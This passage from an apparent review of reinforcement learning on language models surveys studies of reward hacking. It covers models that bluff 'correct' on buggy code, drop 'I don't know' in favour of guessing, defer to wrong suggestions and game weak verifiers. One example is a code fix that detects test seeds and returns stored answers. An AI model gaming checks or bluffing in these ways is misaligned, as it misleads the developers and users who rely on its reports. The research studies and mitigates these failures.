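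Losing solutions harms further training more directly. In a later RL stage with groups of 64 answers, 73% of the groups for problem B would contain a right answer if training started from the base model, and none would if it started from the RL-trained model. A developer who plans such a stage may accept a smaller gain now to keep more solutions available. Chen and colleagues' method mostly skips problems that the model already solves. On OlympiadBench, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5% and raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, while GRPO raised pass@1 to 39.6%.

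## Honesty, instruction following and other behaviour the reward does not check

People want a language model to give correct answers, admit when it doesn't know, and keep to the format or length they asked for. A program that compares final answers with a key checks only the first of these, so RLVR can improve or worsen the other two without anyone intending it.

### Why RL rewards guessing

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a model is given a problem it can only guess at. It produces eight answers, of which one is a correct guess, five are wrong guesses and two are "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven answers each get −0.125. A guess has some chance of earning a reward and "I don't know" has none, so training favours guessing however unsure the model is.

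A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses λ points, a guess that is right with probability q scores q − λ(1 − q) on average, which beats the zero for not answering only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 3 only when it is more than 75% sure. Bottman and Oblomkov trace the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a recognition system should decline to answer.

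Most RLVR runs have no such penalty, and their training problems all have answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this training affects responses to unanswerable questions. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on three sets of such questions: school word problems (UMWP), factual questions such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact (SUM). They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

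On all three sets, they did so less often after RL. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The models' average rates were only between 0 and 20% before RL, so RL removed most of a behaviour that was already unreliable.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. Each cell gives the percentage after ordinary RL, then after RL with this mixture.

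| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| "I don't know", SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| "I don't know", SUM | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
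| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The smallest model learned almost nothing when spoiled problems made up 10% of the mixture but reached about 90% when they made up 30%. It hardly ever said "I don't know" at the start of training, so most of its groups probably contained no such answer to reinforce. Larger shares reduced accuracy on the problems with answers. At 50%, Llama averaged 25% on these problems, compared with 36% without the mixture. About 13% of o3-mini's alterations were faulty, so training may have rewarded the models for giving up on problems they could have solved, which may explain some of the drop.

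Shi and colleagues take the jump on SelfAware as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the scores may not show this. All the benchmarks with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that said "I don't know" to nearly every factual question, answerable or not, would have got the same scores.

RL can also change which mistakes remain. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, sorted false claims about images by whether volunteers noticed them. When they trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a model that takes images and text, with a reward for accuracy alone, its error rate fell from 47% to 19% on the obvious cases but only from 67% to 43% on the elusive ones. A larger share of the remaining errors were therefore ones that people miss, although the reward did not favour concealment. A version trained with larger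 penalties for errors that people often overlook cut the elusive error rate to 35%. In a blind test, ten participants spotted this version's false claims more readily than those of the untrained model.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

Unlike the hallucination study, where the safe answer was honest but earned no reward, Bottman and Oblomkov studied a case in which the safe answer is dishonest and highly rewarded. Their main example is the task described earlier, in which a model judges Python functions correct or buggy. A model that answers "buggy" must supply a failing input, which a program can test. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct", because they can only reveal bugs. If the reward is based on tests, the model will therefore earn it by answering "correct" on any buggy function whose bug the tests miss.

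On such a function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always receives a reward of b. An honest attempt answers "buggy" and gives an input meant to make the function fail. It receives r if the input works, which has probability p, so its average reward is pr. The model should therefore keep making honest attempts when pr/b is above 1. Suppose p = 0.7 and r = 1. If b is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4, and in a group of four bluffs and four attempts the expected advantage is +0.1 for an attempt and −0.1 for a bluff. If b is 0.8, the ratio is 0.875 and the expected advantages are −0.05 for an attempt and +0.05 for a bluff, so the model learns to bluff even though it could find the bug 70% of the time.

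Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on three tasks. In the code task, half the functions were correct and half had one planted bug. The second task used Datalog, a simple logic language, and the model had to decide whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. It could earn b by claiming "derivable" without a proof, but a claim of "underivable" had to include a list of everything that did follow.

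The third task was GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves the advantages unchanged and gives the same form, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The roles are reversed, because "I don't know" now earns the guaranteed reward and a collapsed model falsely claims ignorance.

In the table, a run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict (or, on GSM8K, an answer) at least 60% of the time at the end, and collapsed if it did so at most 20% of the time. Here, p is the success rate before the run.

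| Task and starting model | p | pr/b at which every run collapsed | pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after RL that paid only for proven answers | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after RL that paid only for proven answers | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
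| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants, although most entries come from one or two runs and the code results leave a wide gap. On GSM8K, the critical penalty under the rule is p/(1 − p), or 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 and almost entirely stopped answering at about 9.

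The collapsed Datalog models still represented the difference between derivable and underivable goals. Before RL, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of the model for two-level proofs. Applied unchanged to ten collapsed models, it still gave a random derivable goal a higher score than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. The researchers call this bluffing because the models' answers no longer reflected the difference.

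### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The comparison of pr with b considers only buggy functions. Training also includes correct functions, for which "correct" is the right answer, and updates on these affect the model's answers on buggy ones, as the first-order formula given earlier describes.

Let h be the chance that the model calls a given function buggy. In groups of eight, a buggy function's expected push towards "buggy" is 7 × h(1 − h) × (pr − b). On a correct function "buggy" earns less than "correct", by an amount c, so the push is −7 × h(1 − h) × c. Write W_t for the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy functions and W_o for the sum over the correct ones. Let s be the average inner product between a buggy and a correct function's gradients, divided by the average between two buggy functions. A training step then makes the model more honest about buggy functions when

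W_t × (p̃r − b) − s × W_o × c > 0

Dividing by W_t × b turns this into

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × W_o × c / (W_t × b)

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. In the code task, c equals b. If s is 1 and the model is equally undecided about both kinds of function, κ is 1 and the ratio has to exceed 2. In the example with a ratio of 1.4, the model therefore moves towards bluffing at first. As it becomes surer about the correct functions, W_o shrinks, and once κ drops below 0.4, each step moves it towards honesty.

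Such dips occurred in the Datalog task with two-level proofs, where runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%. The condition became favourable between steps 11 and 18, but honesty began to recover only at steps 29 to 34, partly because the Adam optimiser carries earlier updates forward. On code, where 1 + κ started at about 2.1, honesty in runs at a ratio of 1.25 fell nearly to zero and was still climbing when training ended. Someone who stopped such a run early would wrongly conclude that the reward trained the model to bluff.

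Leaving correct functions out of the training set removes κ. In a run at 1.25 without them, the coder recognised 92% of buggy functions after ten steps, compared with 26% when they were included. But the model in this run ended up calling every correct function buggy, as described earlier.

A very high reward for finding bugs has a similar effect even when correct functions stay in the training set. Training on buggy functions also makes the model more likely to call correct ones buggy, and above a certain ratio this outweighs the effect of training on correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated this ceiling from gradients measured before RL and got about 2.2 for both code models. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, the shares were 45% and 52%. The ceiling is only slightly above the ratio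 at which honesty rises from the first step, so on code almost no ratio avoids both an early dip in honesty and false alarms. On Datalog the calculated ceiling was near 4, higher than any ratio tested.

### A race below the threshold

A model that starts slightly below a ratio of 1 can still end up honest, because practice raises its success rate, p. In the example with b = 0.8, the model has to raise p from 0.7 to above 0.8 before bluffs replace the attempts it learns from.

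Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether such runs survived because the model improved by comparing the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded the honest verdict at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Both therefore gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker gave more for better attempts. At a ratio of 0.95 on two-level Datalog, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.865, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Every lottery run collapsed. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived.

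The researchers also modelled this race and recorded the model's forecast for three-level Datalog at 0.92 before the runs had finished. The forecast chance of survival was 4% to 13% for each run with the checker. None of the three survived, though they ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% under the lottery.

The race suggests a schedule called "generous, then cut". A developer trains at a high ratio until the model's success rate has risen enough, then lowers the reward for honest attempts. On two-level Datalog, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then at 0.95, both calculated from the original success rate, stayed between 89% and 99% honest. On three-level Datalog, the generous phase was RL that rewarded only proven answers, which raised the success rate p from 0.66 to 0.77. The same rewards that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92 then gave the improved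 model a ratio of 1.07, and it ended 78% to 82% honest in three runs. All three runs started from the same improved model, and the two-level result comes from a single run, so the schedule has been tested only lightly.

All these models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and were trained for no more than 200 steps, using GRPO without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would lower the threshold on two-level Datalog to r = b, so a developer using standard GRPO could not simply apply the limit of 1.

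### Following instructions after mathematics training

When a user asks for a proof in French under 200 words, a checker that grades only the mathematics doesn't test the language or the length. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether models follow such instructions while solving mathematics problems. Models that reasoned better often followed instructions less well. Both RL for reasoning and SFT on long worked solutions often reduced instruction following, especially as answers grew longer. Simple fixes restored some of it but made the reasoning worse.

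*ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions about the language, format and length of the reasoning that precedes their answers. It covers many open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and even the best complied less than 25% of the time. Compliance fell further on harder problems. Because the benchmark tests finished models, it cannot separate the effect of RL from that of the rest of their training.

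Reasoning at length may be part of the cause. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning step by step before answering could make a model worse at following instructions, apparently because it paid less attention to the constraints in the prompt. Using a classifier to decide when the model should reason recovered much of the loss, so the model still has much of the skill but fails to apply it after reasoning at length.

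Average scores don't always fall. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RL on mathematics left instruction following almost unchanged. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that the average can rise even when there is a loss of the kind pass@k measures. They trained two models with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems and sampled 32 answers to each prompt in two instruction-following tests. The table gives the change in percentage points.

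| Starting model and test | Average success | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

On prompts that the models had sometimes got right, they moved towards always succeeding or always failing. A typical user would notice an improvement, but a later round of RL would have nothing to reinforce on instructions that a model now never follows.

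Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting models to follow instructions, using a program to check each stated constraint. The models then solved fewer AIME problems, whether they had 4 attempts or 32. They no longer began with a step-by-step derivation and mostly stated an answer first. Token probabilities shifted most at the first token. On AIME, the first token the trained models favoured most had an average probability before training of 1.9% in one model and 0.4% in the other.

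When the researchers controlled how the answers began, the opening affected how often the models reached a correct solution. Much of the apparent loss in mathematics is therefore a change in which approach the models take, and they partly retain the ability to use the other approach.

Doing both kinds of training in sequence did not solve the problem. When mathematics training came second, the share of prompts with a mix of right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. Most of those prompts must have become reliable successes, since the share that the model always got right rose to 47.7%, though Wei and colleagues present the fall as training running out of signal. The 50.8% of prompts on which all 32 answers were still wrong are more worrying.

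When mathematics training came first, the later instruction training sharply reduced mathematics scores. A KL penalty with β = 0.12 mostly prevented this but gave the smallest gains in instruction following, and none of the four settings kept both the mathematics scores and the instruction-following gains. Each run used a single random seed, so the differences between the two orders may vary from run to run. However, average success rose and coverage fell in both models and on both tests.

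### Spillover that helps

If training on one kind of problem can make a model less honest elsewhere, rewarding good conduct in some situations might improve it in others. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). The researchers wrote realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering, each to test a trait under pressure or competing incentives. The traits included honesty, fairness, willingness to accept correction and humility about what one knows. OpenAI mixed a small amount of these conversations into an otherwise realistic RL run.

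The trained model did better than an equal-compute baseline on over 80% of more than 50 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour. Chance alone would give about half, so the effect is broad. However, this share is a poor measure of how large the improvements were, and OpenAI did not publish its training data or environments.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with synthetic conversations and open models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for 100 GRPO steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The model improved on the traits in fields left out of training, and on separate alignment benchmarks. It also became more resistant to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona.

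The same method worked much less well on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, and the second would also make the method less useful for the strongest systems. So far, the open evidence for broad transfer comes mainly from one model.

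### Measuring what makes a trait more common

A developer who finds that a model has become more honest, or less, would like to know which part of the training was responsible. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed a tool for this from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can judge from the answer alone, it is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

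where s is the trait's score in an answer, ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user. An update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.15 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 = 0.06, and flattery rises to 46%, even if the reward never mentioned it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, because the trait spreads by appearing in answers that earn rewards for another reason.

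The demonstration used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. For a weak model choosing among four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess, so deference to the suggestions rose along with accuracy. The running total of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

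The equation is exact, but it needs the probabilities after each update, so it can account for a change only after it has happened. It also gives only the total change, without separating the effects that produced it. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code runs, honesty on buggy functions fell at first, even though the reward already favoured honest attempts, because the influence of correct functions was stronger. The covariance would show the fall but not these two opposing effects.

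Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. Researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several RL pipelines. They argue that debates about why RL makes a trait more common have so far been mostly qualitative, and that developers need to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits in order to remove the cause. The right remedy can depend on which pressure is responsible. In the code task, a developer who saw only the early fall in honesty might raise the reward for finding bugs above the level at which the model starts to call correct programs faulty, when more training at the original reward might have been enough.

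## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised too far

A reward can also be wrong about the quality it is meant to measure. A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, so it overrates some poor answers, and RL makes these more common along with the good ones. Early in training, most of the increase in reward comes from better answers, which usually score higher. Later, a growing share comes from the reward model's mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

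### A simulated human judge

Finding the point where increasing the reward stops improving quality requires reliable scores for a huge number of answers, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true quality. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

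They did this with RL, using PPO and usually no KL penalty, and with best-of-n, which samples n answers from the unchanged model and returns the one the proxy ranks highest. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats. The gain in gold reward was close to

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

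RL: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how steeply the gold reward climbs, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of a and b. The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For RL, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The divergence of best-of-n follows directly from n:

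KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns. The derivation assumes that the model almost never repeats an answer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound whether or not this assumption holds. For a model that gives only two answers, equally often, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100.

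If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2. That is a divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 147.

| Answers sampled (n) | Divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, sampling 60,000 answers is hardly better than sampling four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

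Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence when the language model had 6 billion parameters as when it had 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, although Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward might not follow the pattern.

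Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, then on average the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never decline.

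Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The best known of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human summaries. As divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted this curve well. With loose limits on divergence, the models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

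### Why a KL penalty did not help

RL needed far more divergence from the original model than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n only chooses among the original model's answers, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 adds just 4 nats. In RL, each step starts where the last one ended, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may have nothing to do with the reward, since a model can pick up a new turn of phrase without changing either score.

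Ten nats of RL and ten nats of best-of-n are therefore very different amounts of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty described earlier. In Gao and colleagues' runs, penalised models got more proxy reward at any given divergence from the starting model, but the gold reward did not measurably improve. A stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run early would have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

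This makes sense because the penalty contains no information about which high scores are mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a model held to a tighter limit is still maximising a faulty reward. A penalty can prevent the decline by keeping the model from going past the peak, but a developer without a gold reward can't tell where the peak is.

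### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

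√min(log M, K)

Picking the largest of many random draws gives the intuition. If answers' true rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 2.51 for the best of 100, 3.24 for the best of 1,000 and 3.85 for the best of 10,000. For the best of n answers, it grows as √(2 log n) when n is large. A budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K answers, so it allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so we can't use them to identify anything better than the best of those. The smaller of these two limits determines the gain.

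The proof derives a bound from each limit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

1. Before optimisation, the model's choice of answer is unrelated to the gold reward. A standard inequality then says that shifting its choices by K nats can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The tightest bound comes from t = √(2K)/σ and equals σ√(2K).
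2. The data say nothing about an answer that appears in no comparison, so its expected gain is zero. The total gain therefore cannot exceed the expected gain of the best relevant answer among those compared. On average there are at most 2pM of these, which gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).
3. To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and ranks them all. The model then picks the highest-ranked answer from a random group of about e^K. Because log √M is half of log M, this gain falls short of the upper bound by a factor of about √2 when data is the limiting factor and both limits are large.

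Under this law, extra data helps less and less. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24%. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the divergence budget in line with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The theorem supports only the first half of that advice. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy further never lowers the expected gold reward, though the gain levels off. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from the ways a trained neural network falls short of that ideal.

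Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers to up to 1,000 chatbot prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

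For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The law fitted almost as well when about a third of the labels were wrong, accounting for 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. It also fitted even though the gold scores the researchers inspected were somewhat skewed rather than Gaussian.

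The results clearly show that returns to data diminish, but they hardly establish the square root. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0% with the smallest proxy, and did slightly better than √log M when that proxy learned from noisy labels. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves have almost the same shape over that range. The larger proxies favour the square root, by a small but statistically significant margin when the labels are exact.

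Aouad and colleagues report the same law for an idealised form of RL, but they did not train a language model with it. They weighted each of the 8,192 sampled answers in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's proxy reward and a larger β means stronger optimisation, then calculated the weighted average of the gold reward. In theory, RL with a KL penalty would converge on these weights, and a soft version of best-of-n also approximates them. However, reweighting a fixed set of answers can't produce new ones, and it avoids the undirected drift that added so much divergence in Gao and colleagues' RL runs. It is not yet known whether the law holds for real RL training.

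### When rare errors are enormous

Limiting divergence works only if extremely high scores are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what can happen when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t with probability 1/t². An error of over a million occurs once in a trillion answers. If training raises that rate to one in ten thousand, the average proxy reward goes up by at least 100. The other 99.99% of answers keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence is only about 0.002 nats and the average quality hardly changes. With even larger and rarer errors, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero.

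This isn't possible with Gaussian errors. The chance of an error above t shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2), so raising the average reward by 1 by making such answers more common requires about t/2 nats of KL divergence, which increases with t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

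The heavy-tailed result proves that such bad models exist, but RL might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of quality is less realistic. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on length, which may also be related to quality.

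### Repairing the reward

Since a KL penalty discourages real improvements as well as errors, another approach is to make the reward itself harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement between the models.

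Suppose four of the models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the penalised mean with λ = 0.5 is 1. A second answer that gets 2.5 from all five models scores 2.5 under every rule. The plain mean ranks the first answer higher, although a single model may have overrated it, while the two cautious rules rank the second higher.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With best-of-n, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at n = 12,500, whereas the plain mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Under RL, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably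 reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which made the final model significantly worse.

Ensembles correct errors that their models do not share. Models trained on the same data share some errors, which a penalty for disagreement does not catch. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used real human preferences, found several ways of gaming the reward that ensembles did not prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged the answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell.

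A new reward model can correct errors that an ensemble misses, because its training data can include the answers that exploited the old one. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting an RL run into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × log k to the final gold reward. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run reaches its peak gain of 1.36 at a distance of d = 2.7, and four rounds covering the same distance would gain 3.24. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

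Researchers can also change how the model learns from the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a proxy reward is often wrong where a small change in an answer makes the score jump. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from such answers. In one run, a small Qwen model learned to fool a judge model that had the correct answers. True accuracy collapsed just as the gradient grew, and the penalty prevented the collapse. The gradient penalty also did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. However, it may not help where the reward is wrong over a wide range of answers but changes gradually between them, as with a steady preference for longer answers.

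### Programs that check answers

A program that checks answers is also a proxy, because it tests only part of what the developer wants. Its reward is either 1 or 0, so no error in the reward can exceed 1, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure. But the checker can still accept wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' case for training without a KL penalty is therefore stronger for arithmetic than for software, where tests cover only some of the inputs the code may receive.

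A checker that measures only surface features can fail completely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with a reward for features such as citations and legal jargon. This proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, measured a subtler case. Their models saw descriptions of trains and had to write a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could also pass by listing every eastbound train by name. To detect this, the researchers tested the same rule on a copy of the problem with the trains and cars renamed, where a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

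They then trained two copies of one model with the RLVR method used for Olmo 3, changing only the checker. With the weak checker, a gap between the original score and the score on renamed trains appeared midway through training and kept widening, while with the stricter checker it stayed near zero. GPT-5-mini, a finished OpenAI model, used such shortcuts 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so a model can use extra reasoning to game the check. All this evidence comes from one kind of logic puzzle.

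Wrong answers also get past the tests in real training data for coding agents. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 bug fixes that the developers of an open coding agent had kept in its data because they passed the tests. Rajan ran each fix alongside the reference fix, and a language model reviewed those that behaved differently on cases described in the task. It judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, including one that detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. Estimates ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across reviewers, all of which were language models.

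A faulty test does not necessarily do much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated ones. About half of the answers that only the original tests accepted were actually wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The rate of wrongly rewarded answers did not grow during training, and the model already made the same mistakes before training.

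The difference between these results probably depends on whether one trick works on every task. Listing trains by name passes the weak checker on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same habit. In Zhang's largest group of wrongly rewarded answers, all 55 programs were different, so the model could learn little from one task that applied to another. His models were also small and his runs short, so a stronger model trained for longer might find a trick that works on every task.

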